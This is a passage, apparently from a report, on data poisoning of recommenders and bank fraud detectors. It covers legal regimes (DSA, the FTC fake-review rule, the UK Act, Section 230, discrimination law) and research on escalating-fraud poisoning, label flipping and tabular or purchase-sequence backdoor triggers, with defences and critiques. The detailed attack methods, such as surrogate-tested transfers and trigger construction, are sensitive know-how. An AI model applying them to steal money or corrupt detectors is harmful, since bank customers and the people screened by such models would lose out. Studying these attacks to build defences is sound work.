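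The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024 because it suspects that TikTok didn't properly assess and reduce risks to elections (*Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, 2024). The case covers "coordinated inauthentic manipulation or automated exploitation" of TikTok's recommender, as well as its policies on political advertising and paid political content. For both, the Commission is examining whether TikTok took account of the regional and linguistic features of national elections.

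TikTok replied that it had protected its platform through more than 150 elections and didn't accept paid political advertisements, according to Daily Sabah's *EU launches investigation into TikTok over election 'interference'*. It later said that in 2024 it had removed six covert networks aimed at Romanians. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many networks TikTok missed, or how far the six had spread their videos before TikTok removed them.

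Almost two years later, the Commission was still gathering evidence. On 8 October 2026 a Commission spokesman said that it was requesting a large amount of information from TikTok and that other European elections might provide more evidence, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). The DSA sets no deadline for ending the case. The Commission must send TikTok preliminary findings before it can decide that the company broke the law, or it can end the case by accepting binding commitments.

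The European Commission has issued preliminary findings in a different TikTok case, which it opened in February 2024. In February 2026, it objected to features such as infinite scroll and the highly personalised recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In November it added that the recommender leads people down "rabbit holes" of similar videos, according to ChinaTechNews' *TikTok faces EU charges over 'rabbit hole' algorithm* (2026). Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported that TikTok rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate".

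These findings concern TikTok's own design, so they aren't evidence that it neglected outside manipulation. But one change the Commission wants might also help against fake accounts. It wants the feed to give more weight to users' explicit preferences, which fake likes can't alter.

The DSA doesn't punish the people who ran the accounts or the candidate who gained from them. Other laws may, but a regulator would need better evidence than the fact that somebody benefited. In December 2024, for example, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu.

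### Whether the manipulation was poisoning

Fake likes are data poisoning only if they enter the data a recommender learns from. In 2022, engineers at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, described a recommender called Monolith that continually retrains on users' latest actions and updates the live system within minutes. If TikTok's feed works this way, 25,000 coordinated accounts could have changed its parameters, much as fake users do in the experiments on recommender systems.

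But a feed can also use a video's current number of likes as an input to a trained model. Fake likes then distort the ranking without poisoning the model, and deleting them restores the ranking at once. Some of the campaign may have involved no false data, since paid influencers have real followers who watch their videos. The public evidence doesn't establish how much each of these contributed, so poisoning is plausible but unproven. The Commission doesn't have to settle this, because Article 34 covers manipulation of the service whether or not it changed the model.

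### American rules on fake reviews

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) took effect in the United States in October 2024. It prohibits businesses from writing, selling or buying fake reviews, and from selling or buying fake signs of social media influence, such as followers and views generated by bots. According to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026), star ratings without text and reviews written by AI both count as reviews.

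Unlike the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, this rule allows fines for a first violation. Courts can impose up to $53,088 for each knowing violation, so 1,000 fake reviews could in theory cost $53 million if a court counted each one separately. According to the National Law Review, consumers can't sue under the rule, though they can sometimes sue under state law.

The marketing agency in the cake-tin example would be liable if it wrote fake reviews. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Staff Publishes Guidance on the Consumer Reviews and Testimonials Rule* lists advertising, public relations and reputation management companies among those the rule covers, but not ordinary consumers. The seller would be liable if it bought reviews that it knew or should have known were fake. FTC staff say the site would not be liable for hosting the reviews as long as it didn't write or buy them. Nor would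 it have to investigate whether they are fake, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Staff Issues FAQs on the “Fake Review” Rule*. The site would lose this exemption if it used a false testimonial in its own advertising.

The rule fits some recommender attacks badly. Agents that write reviews, like those in Gu and colleagues' experiment, clearly create fake reviews. But an attacker who only opens product pages, to make a site link two products, doesn't write any reviews. Those visits probably aren't signs of social media influence either, because a shop isn't social media and shoppers never see the number of visits. The FTC could still call the scheme unfair or deceptive, but it usually couldn't seek a fine. The ban on fake followers and views also applies only to commercial purposes, so it wouldn't cover a purely political campaign like the one in Romania.

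Enforcement began slowly. By December 2025, the FTC had alleged a violation in just one case, according to DLA Piper (2025). That case, against the company Growth Cave, was mainly about false earnings claims. Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real* (2025) reports that the FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies on 22 December.

In April 2026 the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements meant to make children taller, of publishing several thousand five-star reviews written by its own employees. It also accused the company of using bots with fake profiles to comment on its Facebook and Instagram pages. The FTC has since finalised a $4 million order against the company, though the case also covered unsupported health claims.

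In May the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service. They allege that it invented local repair businesses and posted five-star reviews of them, according to the National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026). The complaint seeks civil penalties under the rule, as Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* explains. In November the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC claims, including that it suppressed negative reviews, Newsroom America reported. In all three cases the FTC targeted the company that stood to gain, not a platform that someone had deceived.

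### Britain's duty to look for fakes

In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans businesses from submitting or commissioning fake reviews. It also requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones. These rules took effect in April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

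The Act covers reviews and information influenced by them, so it probably applies to a product ranking that uses customers' ratings but not to fake visits that leave no rating.

The CMA had been pressing large platforms to tackle fake reviews before the Act. In June 2025 Amazon promised the CMA, under the older law, to act faster against fake reviews and against sellers who attach a popular product's reviews to a different product. The EU also bans fake reviews and false endorsements, under consumer law separate from the DSA.

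| Law | Whoever runs the fake accounts | Seller or campaign that benefits | Deceived platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | Not covered | Not covered | Liable if it is designated and handled the risk badly |
| FTC rule | Liable if a business creates or sells fake reviews or followers | Liable if it bought them and knew or should have known | Not liable for hosting reviews |
| UK Act | Liable if a business submits fake reviews | Liable if it commissioned them | Liable if it publishes reviews without reasonable precautions |

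The British approach gives a platform a reason to improve its detectors. Under the American rule, a platform that never looks for fake reviews is as safe from the FTC as one that spends millions finding them. One difficulty with the British standard is that detectors miss many fakes and wrongly flag honest customers.

### When a recommendation is the platform's own speech

Someone hurt by a manipulated recommendation might sue an American platform. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what other people post. Courts disagree about whether this protection covers the site's decision to recommend a post.

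In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that the platform's feed had shown her. The federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 didn't block the claim. It relied on a Supreme Court decision from the same year that treated a platform's choices about what to display as constitutionally protected expression. The appeals court reasoned that such choices are therefore also the platform's own speech under Section 230.

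Other appeals courts disagree. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019) and *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the judges treated arranging other people's posts as part of a publisher's ordinary work, with or without an algorithm. The Supreme Court could have settled the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) but decided the case without ruling on Section 230.

Poisoning makes the reasoning in *Anderson* harder to apply. The court treated a feed as reflecting the platform's editorial judgment, but a recommendation produced by fake accounts reflects the attacker's wishes. A platform could argue that it never chose to express that message. The injured person could answer that the platform chose to base its recommendations on strangers' clicks. Even without immunity, the injured person would still have to prove a claim such as negligence, and what the platform knew about fake accounts would matter a great deal.

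### Blaming an attacker for discrimination

An attacker can also poison a model that screens job applicants or borrowers so that it rejects members of one group. Disparate treatment, one of the two main kinds of discrimination claim in American law, requires intent, so an employer has a good defence if a stranger secretly corrupted its model. It loses that defence if it discovers the corruption and keeps using the model.

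Under Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, an employer can be liable for disparate impact without intending to discriminate. A rejected applicant must show that a particular practice disadvantages a protected group. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Blaming an attacker weakens this defence, because planted false records have nothing to do with who can do the job.

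The hypothetical lender whose records an attacker poisoned could defend the small gap that existed before the attack by arguing that income predicts repayment. Proof that false records caused the rest of the gap would clear the lender of intent, but it would also show that most of the gap had no business reason.

The attack could still reduce what an employer pays, because Title VII allows compensation for distress and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. A court can order back pay whether or not the discrimination was intentional. The employer might also recover money from the supplier of the data or the model, if their contract provides for it. Title VII applies to employers, employment agencies and unions, so a claim against the attacker would usually have to rely on other laws.

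The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give them low priority, and in December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive federal money. Job applicants and tenants can still sue, because the order didn't change the statutes. Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into Title VII in 1991, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act also allows such claims.

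Borrowers are in a weaker position. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't explicitly mention disparate impact, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove the concept from its lending regulation. Mortgage applicants may still be able to use the Fair Housing Act, which doesn't cover car loans.

State law can fill part of the gap. Under California regulations in force since October 2025, a court can consider whether an employer tested its hiring software for bias. An employer that compared its approval rates after every retraining would have a better defence than one that never looked, and it might have caught the poison as well. In the EU and the UK, a claim of indirect discrimination doesn't require intent either. (The duties that the EU AI Act adds come in a later section.)

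A company that sells screening software to many employers may also face legal liability. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley says Workday's software helped reject him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used it. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period.

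Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, and Mobley doesn't allege poisoning. But if an attacker poisoned a model that a supplier shares among its customers, every employer using it could start rejecting the same people. Under the 2024 ruling, those people could sue the supplier in a single case instead of suing each employer separately.

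## A bank fraud detector that learns from the frauds it missed

When a bank retrains its fraud detector, it needs to know which of its recent payments were frauds. Investigators check the payments the detector flagged, but nobody checks most of the others, and the bank treats them as legitimate unless somebody complains. A fraud that gets past the detector can then be labelled legitimate in the next round of training. Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, simulated an attacker who uses this mislabelling to steal larger and larger sums. They describe their work as the first on poisoning attacks against fraud detection.

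### How one missed fraud helps the next

The attacker controls some customers' online bank accounts and studies each customer's past transfers. The attacker then sends money to their own account, choosing an amount and time that fit the customer's habits. If the detector flags the transfer, the bank freezes the customer's account and the attacker loses that victim. If the transfer passes, the bank stores it as legitimate, and the attacker waits for the bank to retrain the detector before trying a larger sum.

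The attacker never touches a label, because the bank's own mistake supplies the false one. An outsider who couldn't alter a single record in the bank's files can still put a mislabelled fraud there. (The next section covers attackers who flip labels themselves or plant triggers.)

A missed fraud can help the next one pass in two ways. The first needs no retraining, because the fraud changes the customer's history while the bank's rule stays the same. Suppose a bank flags any transfer above twice the customer's average, and one customer has made ten transfers of €200. The limit is €400, so a fraud of €390 passes. It then joins the customer's history and raises the average to (10 × 200 + 390) / 11 ≈ €217 and the limit to about €435. A second fraud of €430 also passes and raises the limit to €470.

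The second effect comes from retraining. The factor of two is a parameter that the bank fitted to past records. Those records now include the two frauds, each almost twice the customer's average and labelled legitimate, so retraining might raise the factor to 2.1. This customer's limit would then rise to €493.50, and every other customer's limit would rise by 5%. Only this second effect is data poisoning, because it changes the model. Deleting the two frauds from the customer's history would undo the first effect at once.

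Paladini and colleagues' detectors relied heavily on such histories, using figures like the number and total value of a customer's transfers to the same account over the past day, week or month. The software calculated these figures from every past transfer not known to be a fraud, including any missed frauds.

### A simulated theft from thirty customers

An Italian bank supplied anonymised records of real transfers. The attack used about 476,000 transfers made by 58,508 customers between October 2014 and February 2015. The bank's experts had found few real frauds, so the researchers added synthetic ones, modelled on phishing and banking malware, until frauds made up about 1% of the records.

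The researchers built six detectors. Three were a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network. The fourth, a random forest, combined the votes of 40 decision trees. The fifth, XGBoost, built its trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The sixth, an active-learning system, paired the random forest with a model that detects unusual transfers. The simulated attack lasted eight weeks, and the researchers retrained the detectors either weekly or every two weeks. Each run had thirty randomly chosen victims, and the published figures are averages of three runs.

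The attacker first tests each transfer on a surrogate model, to avoid losing victims to clumsy attempts. If the surrogate rates the transfer as too suspicious, the attacker lowers the amount and tries again, until the transfer passes or the sum is no longer worth stealing. When the attacker didn't know the detector, the surrogate rejected about nine in ten candidates. The real detectors then passed between 49% and 83% of the transfers the attacker sent. The surrogate doesn't have to match its target closely for this to work, because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes.

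The white-box attacker had an exact copy of the detector, and the gray-box attacker knew which figures it used and how often the bank retrained it. The black-box attacker knew nothing about the detector but had seen some of each victim's past transfers and trained a surrogate on more than 580,000 older transfers at the same bank. Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that such data is hard to get and that they didn't test a surrogate trained on another bank's customers.

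The attacker also followed one of three strategies. The greedy one aimed to raise the amount by 175% and the number of transfers by 25% in each round. The conservative one aimed for 75% and 40%, and the medium one lay in between.

### How much the attacker stole

Without any knowledge of the detector, the attacker stole between €41,995 and €349,876 from the thirty victims. Knowing the detector's features and retraining schedule didn't help consistently, although the largest theft in that setting was a little higher, at €388,342. With full knowledge, the attacker stole up to €1,029,231. The ranges below cover the three strategies, with retraining every two weeks:

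| Detector | Legitimate transfers wrongly flagged before the attack | Stolen, no knowledge | Victims eventually protected, no knowledge | Stolen, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 4.4% | €187,000–350,000 | 57–67% | €836,000–1,029,000 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | €218,000–309,000 | 54–62% | €461,000–555,000 |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | €231,000–300,000 | 58–70% | €362,000–871,000 |
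| XGBoost | 5.0% | €147,000–265,000 | 71–72% | €363,000–468,000 |
| Random forest | 7.3% | €42,000–65,000 | 87–91% | €265,000–347,000 |
| Active learning | 9.4% | €47,000–63,000 | 83–88% | €213,000–328,000 |

A victim counted as protected once the detector caught any fraud against them, even if the attacker had already taken money. The median time to detection ranged from under three days to 16 days. The detector protected none of the fully informed attacker's victims, because the attacker sent only transfers that their copy of the detector had already approved.

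Paladini and colleagues mostly attribute the differences to the type of model, but the detectors also differed in how readily they raised an alarm. For all six, the higher the false positive rate, the smaller the largest loss to the black-box attacker. The random forest may have protected customers better partly because it flagged more transactions, both fraudulent and legitimate.

*Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Ventura, 2022), a master's thesis supervised by two members of the same group, supports this explanation. Ventura tested eight detectors on the same bank's data. The support vector machine wrongly flagged 17.7% of legitimate transfers, and the black-box attacker stole the least against it. In Paladini and colleagues' study, the support vector machine wrongly flagged only 4.4% of legitimate transfers and lost the most money.

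Even 4.4% would have meant more than 7,000 false alarms in the two test months. A bank that tolerated fewer might lose more money to such an attack than the table shows.

Ventura's attacker stole far more, using a stronger surrogate and disguising more details of each transfer. An attacker with full knowledge who used the conservative strategy took between about €975,000 and more than €2.5 million from 15 victims through transfers within Italy. Transfers abroad, which the detectors treated as more suspicious, brought in €70,000 to €175,000. The thesis is the closest thing to a second test on real bank transfers, but it didn't come after the published study and isn't independent of it. Ventura also warns that generating the synthetic frauds differently would probably have produced very different results. No outside team appears to have repeated the attack on another bank's data.

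### Whether retraining caused the losses

Paladini and colleagues conclude that missed frauds gradually train the detector to treat the attacker's behaviour as normal. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they retrained every detector on the missed frauds and had none retrained without them for comparison. Evasion alone could account for some or most of the lost money.

Evasion also works without poisoning. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020) used a similar surrogate against detectors trained on the same bank's transfers, and 60% to 100% of their frauds passed. In the poisoning study, 49% to 83% passed when the attacker had limited knowledge, and 100% when the attacker had full knowledge. The two studies used different detectors, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that poisoning let more frauds through.

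The growing thefts don't prove that retraining helped the attacker either. When the attacker had limited knowledge, weekly takings rose by an average of 21% to 128%, depending on the detector and strategy. But the attacker planned to steal more in each round, and each missed fraud made the victim's history look more like the next fraud, whether or not the detector was retrained.

There was also very little poison. When the attacker had limited knowledge, the published poisoning rates work out at roughly 55 to 115 missed frauds per run, or 0.01% to 0.02% of the bank's records, which also contained nearly 5,000 frauds with the right label. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023), Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, one of whom works for the payments company Worldline, doubt that even many fraudsters working in parallel could add enough transactions to affect training at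 a large payment system. They add that poisoning may be easier where retraining gives recent data more influence. Paladini and colleagues' detectors favoured recent data only mildly, still counting a transfer from two months earlier about 72% as much as a new one.

A small number of well-chosen records can still matter, as the experiments with backdoors show. The attacker's transfers were probably close to the line between fraud and legitimate payment, where a false label does the most damage. Ordinary missed frauds seem less harmful. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) mixed real frauds into training data that the detector assumed to be legitimate, in two datasets about networks of accounts. In the first dataset, detection of the hardest attack rose from 80.5% to 85.6% when frauds made up 0.8% of the training set, their natural level, but fell to 68.2% when they made up 5%. In the second,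 it fell from 65.5% to 63.5% at the natural level of 1.9% and rose to 70.0% at 5%.

Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference between retraining every week and every two weeks, a comparison that might have revealed an effect of poisoning. The exception was the neural network against a fully informed attacker, who stole €728,843 to €913,697 with weekly retraining and €461,355 to €555,422 with retraining every two weeks. This difference may not be due to poisoning, since the attacker made a new attempt after each retraining and so had twice as many rounds on the weekly schedule.

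A direct test would run the attack twice on the same victims. Both runs would keep the attacker's transfers in the customers' histories, but one would leave them out of the training data. The difference between the two losses would be the loss caused by poisoning. Until somebody runs this test, the €1 million figure is evidence of what evasion and poisoning can achieve together, and the share due to poisoning is unknown.

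### Why outlier filters don't find these frauds

A filter that removes unusual records catches few of these frauds, because the attacker copies the customer's habits. A fraudulent transfer may look more typical than a genuine one for a new car.

Paladini and colleagues tried two anomaly detectors as filters. Against the black-box attacker, the filters had no consistent benefit, with changes in average loss ranging from a 19% fall to a 46% rise. They attribute this variation to the random choice of victims. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models that predict a number, such as a price. Three established defences gave little protection when the attacker kept the poisoned data inconspicuous.

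### Training on artificial frauds

Paladini and colleagues' own defence trains the detector on such frauds before an attacker tries them. The bank picks genuine transfers at random and keeps the amount and time, but replaces details such as the recipient's account and the internet connection. Each altered transfer resembles a theft by somebody who has copied the customer's habits but uses their own device. If the current detector doesn't flag the altered transfer, the bank labels it as fraud, puts it in the training data in place of the original, and retrains the detector. The share of artificial frauds needed in the training data ranged from 10% for XGBoost to 50% for the support vector machine.

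XGBoost benefited most from the defence. With XGBoost as the detector, the black-box attacker stole at most €3,270 from customers, and the gray-box attacker stole nothing. For the neural network, black-box losses fell by between 45% and 82%, leaving losses of €38,868 to €151,665. Against a fully informed attacker, the defence cut losses by 18% to 84% across the six detectors, but in almost every case all the victims still lost money.

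But false positives also rose by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. A detector that had wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate transfers would now flag between 5.7% and 9.1% of them, or roughly 7,000 to 41,000 more per million.

The defence can't work only by making the detectors flag more transfers, even though those with more false alarms had lost less money before it was added. With the defence, XGBoost wrongly flagged at most about 9.2% of legitimate transfers, a slightly smaller share than the active-learning system did without it. The black-box attacker still took at least €46,622 from the customers of the undefended active-learning system.

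The active-learning system was also the only case where the defence increased losses. Its loss to a conservative black-box attacker rose from €46,622 to €61,491 (31.89%). The paper's introduction gives this figure as a reduction, but the results table shows a rise. With weekly retraining, some of the system's losses rose by up to 38.70%. These increases may be due to chance, because the outlier filters produced swings of the same size.

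The defence worked mainly by catching the attacker's first attempt. Median detection times fell to between two and five days, but once one fraud had got through, the detectors were worse at catching later ones. Most of the savings therefore came from preventing evasion, and a bank would get them even if retraining on missed frauds did no harm.

The same researchers designed the attack and the defence, so the defence may work less well in practice than in their tests. Their artificial frauds always come from a new connection, as the simulated attacker's do, but malware that redirects a transfer from the customer's own device would leave the connection unchanged. Paladini and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who changes tactics in response to the defence, although their fully informed attacker knew about it.

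### Eight weeks without a complaint

Besides building a good surrogate, the attacker has to get into each account with malware or phishing, obtain any one-time codes the bank asks for, and see enough past transfers to imitate the customer. Carminati and colleagues needed a month of history, which averaged 18 transfers. For the poisoning attack, the attacker then has to keep that access for up to eight more weeks.

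An attacker with this much control might prefer to empty the accounts on the first day. Patience pays only if the victims don't notice. In the simulation they never did, because Paladini and colleagues assumed that only the detector could protect a customer. The largest theft came to about €34,000 per victim, and many people would notice a loss like that on their next bank statement. Their complaint would stop the thefts from that account and also give the bank the right label. (A later section covers who bears the loss.)

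Attackers who use stolen payment cards face similar limits. Lunghi and colleagues point out that each card costs money and that investigators may block it some time after a payment goes through. An attacker whose payment succeeds therefore can't be sure the bank will keep treating it as legitimate.

### Labels that arrive late

How long a missed fraud stays mislabelled depends on how soon somebody reports it. Card fraud usually comes to light within days or weeks, when customers report charges they didn't make, according to Solozobov's *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026). *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) studied fraud rings on an online platform and had labels for only about 10% of the cases in one incident. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) measured reporting delays for payments made in April and May 2026, using the labels available by October. This excluded frauds that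 nobody had reported by then, so measurements of this kind tend to understate delays.

A bank can't easily fill the gap by watching for changes in its payments. Solozobov simulated delays of 30 to 180 days with a public dataset of about 590,000 transactions. Automatic checks detected every simulated change in what the transactions looked like. They missed changes where the transactions looked the same as before but different ones were fraudulent. An attacker who imitates customers is trying to create that situation.

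The simplest remedy is to wait before treating a payment as legitimate. *SR-Fraud* (2026) describes a detector that changes its rules only after a fixed delay, once most labels have settled. In a replay of past payments, it caught more fraud than conventional detectors, including ones retrained periodically. The replay didn't include a poisoning attack, but the delay should help against one, because a fraud reported in time would never enter training as legitimate. Waiting also makes the detector slower to learn about honest changes in customers' habits, and it doesn't help with frauds that nobody reports.

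Another approach is to stop treating "not reported" as "legitimate". *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) trusts confirmed frauds but treats every other record as uncertain. It assumes that

Pr(no fraud label | the case is a fraud) = η,

and estimates η from the data. If η is 0.1, then 100 of every 1,000 frauds have no fraud label, and the model gives the unlabelled records correspondingly less weight as evidence of honesty. But the method also assumes that η is the same for every fraud, so that the missed ones resemble the confirmed ones. The attacker in Paladini and colleagues' study breaks this assumption by sending only frauds that a detector is likely to miss.

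The same problem affects a bank's estimate of how well its detector works. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that are merely late from labels whose arrival depends on the model's decisions. Late labels still give the bank an accurate estimate, but for an earlier period. If investigators look only at flagged payments, the estimate is biased, because the frauds the detector missed are the least likely to be labeled.

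Checking a random sample of unflagged payments would reduce this bias, but it would find a careful attacker slowly. In the run where the black-box attacker stole €349,876, about 113 frauds got past the detector among some 170,000 transfers. Investigators who checked 1% of the transfers at random would have examined about 1,700 and found about one fraud.

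## Flipped labels, hidden triggers and the record of real attacks

Someone who can change the labels, such as a dishonest employee or a data supplier, doesn't have to wait for the bank to mislabel the frauds it misses. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, reports that flipping 5% of the labels in an insurance dataset cut a fraud detector's recall from 88% to 47%, which means it would miss 530 of every 1,000 frauds instead of 120.

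### Why accuracy hides missed frauds

Recall matters here because overall accuracy can barely register the harm. Suppose a million payments include 2,000 frauds. A detector that misses half of them and raises no false alarms makes 1,000 mistakes, so its accuracy is 99.9%. A detector that never flags anything scores 99.8%. If π is the share of cases that are frauds,

accuracy = 1 − π × (1 − recall) − (1 − π) × (false positive rate).

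Missed frauds alone therefore cannot lower accuracy by more than π. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) applies the same limit to a vehicle classifier whose training data was about 3% trucks. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of all labels, made the model misclassify 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Misclassifying nearly all the trucks should have lowered accuracy by almost three percentage points, so the clean model may already have been poor at recognising them.

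### Tracing the insurance result

The insurance figure comes from Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*. Using a dataset of a million claims, they trained one random forest on the original labels and another on the poisoned ones. Besides the fall in recall, they report that precision fell from 79% to 38% and accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5%, while the false positive rate rose from 0.5% to 2.8%.

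These numbers can't all describe the same test data. A recall of 47% and a false positive rate of 2.8% would give an accuracy of 74.5% only if about 45% of the claims were fraudulent, but the precision figure implies that about 3.5% were. For the clean model, the accuracy figure implies that about 20% were fraudulent, and the precision figure implies about 2%.

The paper is also inconsistent about which labels the researchers flipped. It gives 5% of fraud and non-fraud labels in one passage and 5% of fraud labels alone in another. If 20,000 of the million claims were frauds, flipping only fraud labels would mislabel 1,000 frauds and leave 19,000 correct, which seems too small a change to make the detector miss four times as many frauds. Flipping both kinds would also label 49,000 honest claims as frauds, so only 28% of the claims labelled as frauds would be real ones.

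The fall in recall may partly be a measurement error. The paper's outline of the method lists label flipping before the split into training and test data. If the test labels were flipped too, honest claims mislabelled as fraud would count as missed frauds whenever the detector passed them. Measured recall could then drop steeply even if the detector missed no more actual frauds than before.

In Khan and Abusager's experiment, by contrast, random wrong labels barely affected a random forest, although the classes in the data were about equally common. Zeng and colleagues cite the insurance study as evidence that random flips can do as much damage as carefully chosen ones. The study is weak support for that claim and an unreliable basis for predicting what 5% of wrong labels would do to a working detector.

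### Paying late to change a label

An outsider can sometimes change a label too. In a 2021 experiment described in Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms*, an online shop labelled an order fraudulent if nobody paid for it. An attacker could place an order, leave it unpaid until the shop recorded it as fraud, then pay and have the label changed to legitimate. The attacker might also persuade customer support to change it over the phone.

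The researchers tried to lower the accuracy of two simple classifiers, using 100 poison samples against each. The linear regression model's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the support vector machine's fell from 95% to 81.5%. They needed far fewer samples to get chosen orders misclassified, 21 for the linear model and 12 for the support vector machine.

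The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers generated a small artificial dataset and used knowledge of the model to calculate the best poison. A real attacker would also have to pay for the orders, so the method makes sense only if the later frauds bring in more than the poison costs.

### A trigger in a table of payments

To plant a backdoor in a fraud detector, the attacker needs a trigger that fits into a row of a table. Numbers are easy to change slightly, but nobody can add a small amount to "France" or "married". Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, solved this by converting categories to numbers according to how common they are. If c records belong to a category and c_max belong to the most common one, the category becomes

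(c_max − c) / (c_max − 1).

The most common category becomes 0, and a category that occurs only once becomes 1. The trigger is a fixed list of amounts to add, one per column. The attacker uses a surrogate model to find amounts that push records towards the answer they want while keeping them close to the most common values. They then add the trigger to some training records, change the labels, and convert the numbers back into categories. Since the trigger is chosen to mislead even a clean model, some of its success may come from evasion rather than poisoning.

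Across five main datasets and four kinds of model, poisoning 1% of the records usually made the trigger work more than 90% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary records hardly changed. The attack also succeeded about 97% to 100% of the time on models that Google's AutoML service trained on data with 2% of records poisoned, and the service gave no warning.

Only one of the five datasets concerns fraud. It contains 284,807 card payments, all described by numbers, so it doesn't test the new treatment of categories. When the attacker aimed to make payments look legitimate, most of the published success rates were between 99.85% and 99.88%. The dataset has only 492 frauds, and a single failure among them would lower the rate to 99.80%, so the published rates almost certainly include legitimate payments. If the researchers put the trigger on payments of every kind, a clean detector would score about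 the same, because it passes nearly all payments anyway. The result therefore doesn't establish that the backdoor hid any frauds.

The evidence is better for the opposite attack, in which the trigger makes the detector flag honest payments. With 1% of the records poisoned, it worked at least 99.7% of the time on all four models, and a clean detector would flag almost none of those payments. An attacker could use this to get a competitor's payments blocked. But 1% of the records is about 2,850, enough to raise the number of recorded frauds almost sevenfold, and a bank would probably notice that. Somebody making a payment also couldn't set most of the columns at will, because they are statistical mixtures of undisclosed details.

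Tajalli and colleagues tried several ways to detect the poison. On a census dataset, one anomaly detector caught none of the 520 poison samples, and another caught 94 but also flagged more than half of the clean records. Two tests designed to expose backdoored models found nothing on any dataset, and a third, which looks for poison samples in the model's internal representations, failed in more than three quarters of cases.

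On the card data, removing most of a model's internal units and briefly retraining it cut the backdoor's success rate to 0.15% in one model but left it at 91.5% in another. On two other datasets, retraining on data whose patterns had shifted reduced the success rate to between 19% and 24% for one kind of model, but the rate stayed above 91% for another.

Some newer models for tables read a set of labelled records together with each new case, so they don't need retraining for each task. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes tests of label flipping and triggers in the labelled records. Deleting the poisoned records would restore the right answers, as would deleting poisoned documents from a document collection.

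### Rare purchases as triggers

A bank may also give a model a customer's purchases in order. Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues (2024), in *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, used sequences of merchant category codes, the standard numbers that identify types of business. The trigger was one or two rare codes at the end of a customer's history. This would be far easier to use than a trigger spread over dozens of columns, because a customer could activate it by shopping at the right type of business.

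The models predicted whether a customer would leave the bank, which of two age groups the customer belonged to, and whether the customer was married. None of the three datasets involved fraud. Even when trained on unpoisoned data, the models were right only 55% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers poisoned 10% of the training sequences and gave them the opposite label. In one version, they started from a clean model and changed only its internal representation of the two rare codes, which left accuracy on ordinary customers exactly the same. The trigger produced the wrong answer for 82% to 86% of customers in the marital-status data, but only 41% to 67% in the data on departing customers. At 41%, the attack had little effect, since the clean version of that model was already wrong 38% of the time.

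Another version had one part to detect the trigger, one to answer normally and one to give the attacker's answer. The last part gave that answer for 95% to 99.9% of customers with the trigger. Only someone who designs the model could build this, so it goes beyond data poisoning.

Ermilova and colleagues wanted the poisoned model to pass a simple check in which the bank compares its answers with a known clean model's. In the data on departing customers, an ordinary poisoned model gave the same answer as the clean one for 62% of customers, and the three-part model did so for 81%. In the age data, the three-part model matched the clean one less often than the ordinary poisoned model did, 71% against 75%, so the three-part design didn't always make the poisoning harder to detect this way.

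### Label audits and trusted test sets

A label audit looks for records whose labels seem wrong. A common method finds each record's k nearest neighbours, the records most similar to it, and calculates

suspicion = (neighbours with a different label) / k.

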